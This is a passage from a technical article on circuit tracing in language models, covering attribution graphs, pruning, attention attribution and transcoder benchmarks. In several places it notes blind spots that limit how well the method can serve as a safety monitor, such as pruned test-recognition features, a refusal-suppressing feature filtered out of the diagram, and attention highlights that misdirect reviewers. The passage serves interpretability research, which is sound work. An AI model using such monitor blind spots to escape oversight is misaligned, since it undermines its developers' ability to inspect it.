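The weight is how much the target's *preactivation* rises per unit of source activation. A feature's preactivation is its value before a threshold determines whether it is active. In the formula, **d**ₛ^ℓ is the vector the source writes to layer ℓ, and **e**ₜ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix J_ℓ maps the encoder vector back to the layer and token position where the source wrote. It sums over every route from there to the target, whether directly along the residual stream or through attention heads. A head that gives the source's position an attention weight of 0.6 scales what it copies from there by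 0.6.

Software can compute the edge weights without computing J_ℓ. It places the target's encoder vector at the point where the target reads the stream, then runs a backward pass, the calculation that finds gradients during training. It stops gradients at the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators, so only linear paths count. The pass produces a vector at every earlier layer and position, and the edge weight is the dot product of that vector with what the source wrote there. For a token, the source vector is its embedding (the vector that represents it when it enters the model), and for an error node it is the error itself.

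One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so a full graph takes one pass for each active feature and each output. On long prompts, the software can start from the output and repeatedly trace the most influential remaining feature. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* stopped at 7,500 features. It traced back from enough candidate output tokens to cover 95% of the model's probability, up to a maximum of ten.

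The edges into a feature sum exactly to its preactivation:

$$h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

This follows because the residual stream is a sum of a token embedding, MLP outputs and attention outputs. Each MLP output is a sum of feature contributions and an error. Each attention output, once its pattern is frozen, is a fixed linear function of earlier residual streams, which break down in the same way. Repeating this back to the first layer leaves only embeddings, feature contributions and errors. The target computes the dot product of this total with its encoder vector, which equals the sum of each term's dot product with that vector.

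Some models and dictionaries also have bias terms, which add a constant. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to image-generating diffusion models, the edges sum to the preactivation minus that constant.

The sum describes the preactivation on this prompt, but it doesn't always predict what would happen if a source were removed. Suppose two sources each contribute 2 to a feature whose threshold is 3. The feature is active at 4, but removing either source would leave 2 and switch the feature off rather than halve its activation.

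### A worked example: influence and the two scores

In a small made-up graph, a token *e* feeds feature *f*₁. Feature *f*₂ receives input from *f*₁ and an error node *r*, and both features feed the output. The last column shows each edge's weight divided by the total entering its target.

| Target | Incoming edges | Sum | Normalised edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | *e*: 2.0 | 2.0 | *e*: 1.00 |
| *f*₂ | *f*₁: 3.0, *r*: 1.0 | 4.0 | *f*₁: 0.75, *r*: 0.25 |
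| Output | *f*₂: 4.0, *f*₁: 1.0 | 5.0 | *f*₂: 0.80, *f*₁: 0.20 |

If both features are above their thresholds, *f*₁ has an activation of 2 and *f*₂ has an activation of 4. The edge from *f*₁ to *f*₂ is then 3.0, which is the activation of *f*₁ (2) multiplied by the weight (1.5).

A node can affect the output directly or through other nodes. Its *influence* is the total strength of all its paths to the output, where the strength of a path is the product of its normalised edges:

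- *f*₂ has only its direct edge, so its influence is 0.8.
- *f*₁ has a direct edge of 0.2 and a path through *f*₂ worth 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, for a total of 0.8.
- *e* acts only through *f*₁, so its influence is 1.00 × 0.8 = 0.8.
- *r* acts only through *f*₂, so its influence is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

For a large graph, the software puts the normalised edges in a matrix Â, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Its square Â² holds the strengths of all two-step paths, its cube those of all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix is their sum:

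$$\hat A_{t,s}=\frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{s'}|A_{s'\to t}|},\qquad B=\hat A+\hat A^2+\hat A^3+\cdots=(I-\hat A)^{-1}-I$$

The absolute-value bars mean that negative edges count by their size. In the example every edge is positive, so influence equals a node's share of the output. Of the 5 units, 4 trace back to *e* and 1 to *r*. When signs are mixed, influence and share of the output can differ a great deal. If one source adds 5 to a target and another subtracts 4, their normalised edges are 0.56 and 0.44, although the target receives a net input of only 1. Influence therefore measures how much a node matters to the calculation, regardless of whether it makes the output more or less likely.

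Every path traced backwards ends at either a token or an error node, so the influences of these two kinds of node add up to 1. The *replacement score* is the share from tokens. In the example it is 0.8, so 80% of the influence on the output comes from the prompt through features alone.

The *completeness score* takes each node separately and gives partial credit. Zhuo and colleagues write it as a weighted average:

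$$\text{Completeness}=\frac{\sum_v B_{\text{out},v}\,f_v}{\sum_v B_{\text{out},v}}$$

Here *f*ᵥ is the share of node *v*'s input that does not come from errors, and the sum covers the features and the output. The output has a weight of 1. It gets all its input from features, and *f*₁ gets all its input from the token, so both have a share of 1. The share for *f*₂ is 0.75. The score is therefore (1 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 2.4 / 2.6, or about 0.92.

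A single missing feature can make the scores differ much more. Suppose the dictionary had no feature for *f*₁, so that its contributions became errors. No path from the token would reach the output, and the replacement score would drop to zero. Completeness would still be 0.8 / 1.8, or about 0.44, because 80% of the output's direct input would still come from *f*₂. The replacement score therefore matters more to an analyst who needs to trace a suspicious answer all the way back to the prompt.

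Both scores describe the local replacement model, and neither measures *mechanistic faithfulness*, the degree to which that model uses the same internal steps as the original. A graph with almost no error could still be wrong about how the original model works.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They first rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by its normalised strength times the influence of its target node, and keep the top edges that together make up 98% of the total score. They chose these thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to read.

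With these settings, pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%. The table shows how the threshold affected the graph for one prompt, in which the model had to complete the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group". Pruned nodes count as errors in the score.

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
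|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the pruning threshold from 95% to 80% removed about three quarters of the nodes and reduced completeness by 0.17. That is probably a good trade for an analyst with limited time, but it is risky for a safety monitor because pruning ranks nodes by their influence on one output token. A feature for recognising a test could be active on the prompt and still be pruned if it had little effect on that token.

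### A real graph: from three words to "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer research model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the acronym. The tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) marks capitals separately, so "DAG" is a single token and the model had to produce all three letters at once.

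The pruned graph still had many features with nearly the same role. For example, three responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, all that matters is that the word starts with D, and all three had positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers grouped such features into a *supernode* and treated it as one step. They did this by hand because the automatic clustering methods they tried did not produce all the groupings they needed. *ADAG* (2026) automates both the grouping and the description of each group, although its experiments used the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features.

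The simplified graph has three main paths, one from each word that supplies a letter. Features for "Digital" activate features that promote an acronym starting with D. Features for "Analytics" activate others that promote an A in second place, and features for "Group" do the same for a final G. Attention heads carry this information from each word to the end of the prompt, where MLP layers amplify it. The first two paths meet in features for "DA", and later features for the whole of "DAG" promote the output token. Each word's supernode also has a weaker, more direct route to the output through attention alone.

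Other features reflect that the text is in an acronym and that the N is already there. The word "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph doesn't show because the attention patterns are frozen.

### Testing the graph by intervention

A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing features in that model. In the worked example, switching off *f*₁ should lower *f*₂ from 4 to 1 and the output from 5 to 1, as long as 1 is still above *f*₂'s threshold. If the output barely changed, the graph would be wrong about how *f*₁ affects it.

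Ameisen and colleagues hold the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers at precomputed values to avoid counting a feature's effect twice. They call this *constrained patching*. The layers after that range run normally, except that the attention patterns stay frozen.

For the acronym, each feature in a supernode was set to the negative of its original value. Suppressing a word's features weakened the features for its first letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" features. The layers also matched the graph, which placed the letter features that follow "Analytics" in layer 13 and beyond. The effect of suppressing "Analytics" levelled off when the intervention's layer range ended just before layer 13. It shrank as the range extended further into the later layers, because holding their MLP outputs fixed prevented the change from spreading.

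These results support the overall path, but the test is lenient. The graph's edge and the intervention use the same decoder and encoder vectors, so the effect of one feature on the next is almost certain to appear, and only the effects further along the chain really test the path. The test is also lenient because the researchers reported, for each supernode, the layer range with the largest effect on the output.

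The size of the change also matters. Reversing the single feature for an A in second place had only a minor effect on the output, and Ameisen and colleagues had to set it to minus five times its original value to see a clear effect. They suspect this overcompensation is necessary because their features capture only part of the mechanism.

Anyone can run the same steps on open models with *circuit-tracer*, a free library on PyPI that computes a graph, displays it and lets the user change its features. Anthropic says two participants in its fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed the library.

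### Global weights and interference

A safety team would prefer a single wiring diagram that holds for all prompts. It could then look up everything that activates a feature for deception, including combinations that no test prompt has triggered. The fixed part of the link between two transcoder features seems to offer such a diagram. For a CLT, this *global weight* is

$$V_{s\to t}=\Big(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1}\mathbf{d}_s^{\,\ell}\Big)\cdot\mathbf{e}_t$$

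Global weights cover only the direct part of an edge. The rest passes through attention heads and changes with the attention patterns, so a diagram of global weights would be incomplete even if every weight in it were meaningful.

Global weights have been readable in some narrow areas. Among features active on two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues found that a feature for numbers ending in 5 received input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general feature for harmful requests received input from features for particular kinds of harm. That is close to what a safety team would want, but most of the global connections the researchers examined were hard to understand.

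The main obstacle is *interference*. Because features in superposition overlap, the dot product between two of them is rarely zero, even if the model never uses one to affect the other. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) demonstrates this in small networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. When the researchers trained two such networks from different random starts, the useful weights were positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complex network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate them. The researchers call these findings preliminary.

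In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the same problem in a trained one-layer transformer. To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model had to predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight changed the prediction, the prediction got worse. The model could work despite this weight because the effects of other paths outweighed it.

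Turner and colleagues then measured how much each weight affected the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the prediction loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. However, the model's 2.9 million parameters had expanded into about 331 million global weights. The researchers estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.43% of these, or about 8 million weights. Filtering out interference therefore still leaves a description larger than the original model, which has only one layer. Turner and colleagues think that a different set of basic units might give a sparser description.

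A cheaper filter uses data on which features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each global weight by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s\,a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

where 𝔼 is the average over many tokens. If two features are never active together, the result is zero, whatever their global weight. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee. It also removes connections a monitor might need. A feature that reliably suppresses another is seldom or never active at the same time, so the filter treats the suppression as interference. A feature that switches off a refusal could disappear from the diagram for this reason.

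Studying a single prompt avoids most of this trouble. An inactive source has zero activation, so all its edges are zero, and the graph leaves out inactive targets. Only the features active on the prompt remain, out of the millions in a CLT. Olah and colleagues give this as their main reason for studying attribution graphs, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes the method as well suited to finding the circuit behind a single query.

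A monitor would need a new graph for each prompt and each output token to be explained. Explaining every token of a 500-token reply would mean tracing edges back from the output 500 times.

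## Attention: the part that frozen patterns do not explain

An attribution graph holds the attention patterns fixed, so it leaves out how the model computed which tokens to copy information from. On some prompts, that computation determines the answer.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

For each token, a head computes a *query* vector from the residual stream at that position, and a *key* vector at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key is an attention score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, called the attention pattern. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the *values*, and writes the result to the stream through an *output* matrix.

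Elhage and colleagues split this process into two circuits. For a head working at position *p* and attending to positions *r*,

$$S_{p,r}=\mathbf{x}_p^{\top}W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_r,\qquad A_{p,r}=\frac{e^{S_{p,r}}}{\sum_{r'}e^{S_{p,r'}}},\qquad \mathbf{o}_p=\sum_r A_{p,r}\,W_{OV}\,\mathbf{x}_r$$

The matrix *W*_QK combines the query and key weights, and *W*_OV combines the value and output weights. The *query-key (QK) circuit* determines where the head attends, and the *output-value (OV) circuit* determines what it copies from there. The formula omits a constant that models divide each score by.

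A standard attribution graph freezes every attention pattern *A*, so it covers only the OV circuit of attention. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, still treats where the model attends as unexplained by these graphs.

### Two graphs that miss the important step

Ameisen and colleagues published two prompts on which their method failed. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph had edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output, so it showed that the name had appeared before, but not why the model copied that word rather than another.

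Researchers already had a likely explanation from small models. Elhage and colleagues had found *induction heads*, which continue repeated patterns by attending to the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared. These heads appear only in models with at least two attention layers, because an earlier head has to mark "Sally" as the word after "Aunt". Older methods could reveal this mechanism, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could be considered a step backward in this respect.

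The other prompt asked when World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered B. The graph traced this answer to the letter "B" and the tokens after it, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found three features by hand that fire on the correct option and confirmed through interventions that these were crucial, but could only guess how they affected attention.

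The second failure matters more for safety because nobody had a ready explanation for it. If the question had been whether to report a security breach, the same kind of graph would show the model copying the letter of its chosen option, but not why it chose that option. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

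Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added part of what was missing. Their method, *QK attribution*, relies on the attention score being bilinear, which means that doubling either the query-side or the key-side vector doubles the score. An SAE can rewrite each of those vectors as a sum of features, a bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

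$$S_{p,r}=\sum_i\sum_j a_i^{\,p}\,a_j^{\,r}\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,\mathbf{d}_j\right)+\text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

Here *i* runs over the features active at the query position and *j* over those active at the key position. Each *a* is an activation and each **d** a decoder vector. The terms add up to the score, and software can list them by size. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which make the weights depend on the tokens' positions, so part of a score can come from position rather than from any feature.

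In a made-up example, a head at the second "Aunt" can attend to either "Sally" or "Bob". An "aunt" feature on the query side has an activation of 2. On "Sally", a feature for names of aunts and uncles has an activation of 3. The weight between the two features is 0.5, so the pair contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. The query-side bias adds 1 for any first name.

| Position | "Aunt" with "name of aunt or uncle" | Bias with "first name" | Score | Attention |
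|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally | 3 | 1 | 4 | 95% |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5% |

Removing the feature for names of aunts and uncles would lower Sally's score to 1 and split the attention evenly. If the feature stays but the text also contains a third name with a score of 6, Sally's attention drops to about 12%, although every term in her score is unchanged. QK attribution explains the scores, but attention also depends on how each score compares with the others.

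### Bringing heads into the graph

An analyst also needs to know which heads to examine. An ordinary edge between two transcoder features adds up the effects along every route through the attention layers between them, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 16 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, five layers allow 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, sequences of heads.

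Kamath and colleagues avoid this by putting features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one. They train SAEs on the residual stream and split each edge into a part that passes through attention, a part that passes through the MLP layer and a part that stays in the stream. The attention part is a sum over heads, and head *h* contributes

$$a_s\,a_t\left(\mathbf{d}_t^{\top}W_{OV}^{h}\,\mathbf{d}_s\right)A^{h}_{p_t,p_s}$$

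where *s* is the source feature and *t* the target. They call this contribution a *head loading*. An analyst picks an edge, finds the heads with the largest loadings and reads the QK attributions for those heads.

Explaining attention this way gives up much of what transcoders achieved for the MLP layers. Edges through those layers are no longer linear, so they may be hard to interpret or hold only for the prompt at hand. The researchers had tried two alternatives that put sparse features on the attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

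### What the case studies found

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied the name attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles specifically. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the key side of the important heads, roughly 3–10% of all heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They suspect that they had to alter so many heads because later heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

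The multiple-choice result was more informative. A small group of heads tended to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing those features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer. This explains how the model picked the option it had marked as correct. It is less clear how it came to mark 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

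In the most surprising case, the model answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when the prompt said red instead. In both graphs, the answer traced back to fairly generic features on the word "banana", with no obvious reason for the different outcomes. Different attention heads carried the information in each graph. "Concordance heads" attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and "discordance heads" did so when it did not. A standard graph would have hidden this difference because it adds all the heads together.

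Kamath and colleagues then suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the query input to these heads, which flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The researchers found no clear signs in either case that the model first worked out the answer and then compared it with the one in the prompt. A safety team might want to watch such heads for signs that a model recognises a statement as false, although the evidence so far comes from a few short questions.

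### What one prompt does not reveal about a head

An explanation that works for one prompt may not describe what a head does in general. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for studying heads across large samples of text, using features from a weakly causal crosscoder. It re-examines a head that had helped answer the multiple-choice question. None of the examples that activated this head most were multiple-choice questions. The head also helped with tasks such as classifying sentiment and following a dialogue, apparently by finding content that the model had marked as relevant. An alarm based on the assumption that this head is an "answer selector" would therefore go off on a lot of unrelated text.

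Another head linked the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The QK attributions on individual examples suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had shown any sign of this limit. An analyst who studied only a few prompts could miss a harmful behaviour with a similarly narrow condition.

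Much of the work is still manual. The attributions include negative terms that lower a score, but no software picks out the important ones. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by giving A higher scores. Their method examines one pair of positions at a time, so it cannot detect such a rule.

### Replacing attention with sparse parts

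A more ambitious approach is to do for attention layers what transcoders do for MLP layers. An early attempt, *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, noted that most of the variation in queries and keys has no effect on later behaviour. It therefore trained sparse query and key dictionaries to reproduce attention patterns rather than the query and key vectors. Anthropic's researchers also described multitoken transcoders on their Transformer Circuits Thread, in which each feature has its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. This method helps show what attention copies, but it takes the patterns from the original model without explaining them.

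*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the attention patterns as well. Its method, Lorsa, gives each layer far more heads than the original but allows only a few to be active on each token. Each Lorsa head writes in a single direction, and groups of heads share one of Lorsa's own learned QK circuits. He and colleagues compare Lorsa to a transcoder because both predict a layer's output from its input.

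Lorsa is now part of a public graph-building tool. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced graphs for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B that combine Lorsa heads with transcoder features. Selecting a Lorsa head shows the feature pairs that contributed most to its attention. The dictionary labels in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* suggest that each layer has about 16,000 Lorsa heads, with 64 active on each token.

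*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) describes an attempt to replace all of GPT-2's attention and MLP layers with transcoders, using one kind for queries and keys, another for values and a third for the MLP layers. The query and key transcoders each use about 10 to 20 active features per token, with more in later layers. That leaves 100 to 400 feature pairs for each head and pair of positions, which is few enough to inspect for a chosen edge. The quality of the query and key transcoders depends on how well they reproduce the attention patterns. This is a demanding test because, after softmax, an error of 1 in a single score changes that position's weight relative to the others by a factor of about 2.7.

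GPT-2 and Qwen3-1.7B are tiny by current standards, and larger dictionaries may not be enough for the approach to work on advanced models. Luger and colleagues argue that describing even a single-purpose head may take many dimensions. Methods whose features each write in one direction would split the head's behaviour into many pieces, and their QK circuits would still be hard to read. Luger and colleagues also know of no confirmed case of attention superposition, where one behaviour is spread over several heads, in a real language model. Lorsa was designed on the assumption that such superposition is common enough to be worth untangling.

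Developers could instead change the model so it has less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained a model further to make its attention sparse, then built attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders. To account for 90% of the attribution, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2. The graphs explain the retrained model, so a monitor would benefit only if the developer deployed that version.

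### Long agent transcripts

When an agent has read many web pages and emails before acting, an investigator would want to know which passage influenced the action and why the model gave it weight. The published case studies, however, mostly use prompts of a sentence or two. Luger and colleagues report that researchers have studied long-range attention heads less than other heads, and they specifically suggest future work on the role of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

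Long transcripts also make the method harder to apply. In a transcript of 10,000 tokens, each head compares the last token with 10,000 positions. If 100 features are active at each position, a full list of QK attributions for that token would have 100 million terms per head. An analyst can shorten the list by examining only the positions that received the most attention. But if an agent broke a rule because it didn't attend to the line stating the rule, the shortened list would omit that line.

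Even the most attended position can be misleading. Luger and colleagues studied a passage about a trip to Zambia in which a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied Zambia features to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, and the later head, which tends to link places that do not belong together, was responding to those features. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A monitor that highlighted the most attended words in an agent's transcript could therefore send a reviewer to a harmless line instead of the instruction that mattered.

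## Measurements on ordinary text: how much of the computation is captured

An attribution graph can explain only as much of the MLP layers' computation as its transcoder reproduces. Researchers measure this by running ordinary text, such as passages from patents or dialogue, through the model and comparing the transcoder's output with that of the MLP layers.

### Error, sparsity and the next token

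Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) of several sizes on two models. The largest for their 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, they used 30 million features and about five times as much training text. The error was still 21.7%, with 235 features active per token.

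An error of 11.5% matters because every layer adds its own. When the CLT replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model at once, the most likely next token matched the original model's in only 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by sampling tokens at random and keeping only those that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to filter out "boring" ones. For such tokens, another candidate may be almost as likely, so a small error can change the top prediction. The match rate is probably higher on unfiltered text. Attribution graphs add the errors back, so the 50% figure describes the CLT alone.

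Open CLTs from 2026 leave out similar or larger shares:

| CLT | Model | Active features per token | Share left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | 88 | 11.5% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 235 | 21.7% |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | under 100 (Llama) | 20–30% |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 360 | 27.1% |

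The teams used different text and may have normalised their errors differently, so small differences between rows mean little. All these models are far weaker than the best ones developers now deploy.

A lower error does not necessarily make individual features more useful. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became narrower as the CLT grew. An alarm tied to one feature could therefore detect fewer cases of a concept after a switch to a larger, more accurate dictionary.

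### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders compared

In Anthropic's tests, CLTs beat per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. The difference in the graphs is clearest on one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". With 10 million features each, the CLT had a completeness score of 0.80 and the PLTs 0.78. The replacement scores, which count only influence traced all the way back to the prompt, were 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the PLTs.

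Path length can account for most of that gap. If about 80% of the input at each step comes from features, a path keeps 80% of its influence after one step, 64% after two, and so on. On the capital-city analogy described earlier, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs. Raising each completeness score to the power of the matching path length gives

$$0.80^{2.3}\approx 0.60,\qquad 0.78^{3.7}\approx 0.40$$

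which is close to the two replacement scores. This is only a rough calculation, since the path lengths come from a different prompt, but it suggests that the CLT's advantage comes mainly from having fewer steps at which to lose the trail.

Ameisen and colleagues chose these prompts as illustrations, but they also tested 260 short passages and published the averages as charts. Switching from PLTs to CLTs improved results more than any other change in method. Adding features also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns. Part of the CLTs' advantage could come from their extra decoder weights. With equal training compute, CLTs were better on some measures and about equal on others.

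Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode ran a more even comparison for their 2025 review on Neuronpedia. They trained several kinds of transcoder on GPT-2, each with roughly the same number of parameters, which gave the PLTs four times as many features as the CLTs. Across 260 curated prompts, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than PLTs for a given number of active features, but the difference was not dramatic. Results on Llama 3.2 1B were similar. A team that cannot train a CLT could therefore still get useful graphs from PLTs.

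The independent evidence also favours transcoders over sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features were harder to describe accurately than transcoder features. They tested single features, so their result does not show that a graph built from them is complete.

### When the scores disagree

Reconstruction error is the easiest of these measures to optimise, and Lindsey and colleagues found that it usually tracks the replacement score within one type of transcoder. It is a poor basis for comparing different types. On GPT-2, skip transcoders had lower error than ordinary PLTs but no better replacement scores. Their linear map passes on errors from earlier layers, which improves reconstruction but not the replacement score. On Llama, skip transcoders had an overall advantage over PLTs, though a smaller one than CLTs had.

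Matching the model's predictions more closely did not solve the problem either. Lindsey and colleagues trained a set of GPT-2 skip transcoders together to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. Unexplained variance hardly changed, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye and colleagues tried to optimise the replacement score directly and got unstable, noisy results.

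Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for their open CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Anthropic's scores are lower, at 0.61 and 0.80, but they come from different models and prompts, so we can't conclude that the open CLTs are better.

None of these scores measures whether a transcoder preserves the geometry of the model's representations. Lindsey and colleagues point to evidence that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for the same sums instead show "lookup table" features for particular combinations of inputs. The replications reproduced many of Anthropic's original findings, mostly on small models and simple behaviours. In many other cases, error nodes were so common that researchers could not trace the important paths.

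### Neurons as a baseline

A model's own neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error when all of them are included, so dictionaries are worth training only if they improve on neurons. Ameisen and colleagues made neurons sparse by setting every activation below a cutoff to zero, over a range of cutoffs. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders both did substantially better than these neurons on every measure.

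More recent work suggests that this baseline was too weak. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They used 300 pairs of sentences to rank neurons and SAE features by influence. They kept the top-ranked units, set the rest to their average activations, and checked on 40 new pairs whether the model still preferred the right verb form. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve this preference almost completely, so neurons performed about as well as SAE features.

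Two changes produced this result. The first was to use the neurons inside an MLP layer instead of the coordinates of the layer's output vector, which earlier comparisons had often used. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was a better method of estimating each unit's influence, which closed the remaining gap. However, Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs, not CLTs, and choosing between "is" and "are" is far simpler than any behavior a safety monitor would look for.

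Shabalin and Piotrowski compared PLTs with neurons, keeping only the most active neurons on each token and treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. In Gemma 3 4B, these neurons at first did as badly as Anthropic had found, with a larger error than always guessing the average output would give. The researchers then trained one linear map to correct the output of the neurons they had kept. This brought the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, although the reconstruction error was still much higher than the transcoders'. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

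Which method did better depended on the measure:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Matching the model's predictions | Neurons better, after the linear correction |
| Reconstructing MLP outputs | Transcoders better |
| 113 yes-or-no classification tasks | Neurons equal or better against all eight transcoders tested |
| Finding a unit for a common two-word phrase | Transcoders far better (75.6% against almost none) |
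| Replacement score with 10–100 active units | Google's Gemma Scope transcoders better than neurons; TopK transcoders not |
| Interpretability of the strongest activations | About equal |
| Interpretability across all activation strengths | Transcoders better |

Larger dictionaries did not contain many more stable features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders on the same layer, each with a million features, and only about 22,000 features appeared in both. The layer itself has 20,480 neuron directions, counting positive and negative separately. These experiments covered only PLTs, on base models of up to 27 billion parameters, so Anthropic's finding that CLTs beat neurons has not yet been tested against the stronger neuron baseline.

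### Are dictionaries necessary at all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much broader case for neurons. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons and circuits without first separating them into learned features. A preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B counted the positive and negative directions of each neuron, which he calls poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

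The disagreement is partly about why a neuron responds to several things. If superposition is the cause, the combination can be arbitrary, and researchers need a dictionary to separate the parts. Cammarata thinks most cases come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to more related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase does not contain "iy", but the neuron's training history explains the connection. On this view, a dictionary splits up groupings that are meaningful within the model.

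The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges that it changes with how weak activations are counted. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He describes the figure as a broad indication, not a precise score.

Many readers compared it with a much lower figure from 2023, when an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that the two numbers do not measure the same thing. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a somewhat fairer comparison. Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so most of the uncertainty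 comes from the definition of "one main meaning" and the tools used to label neurons.

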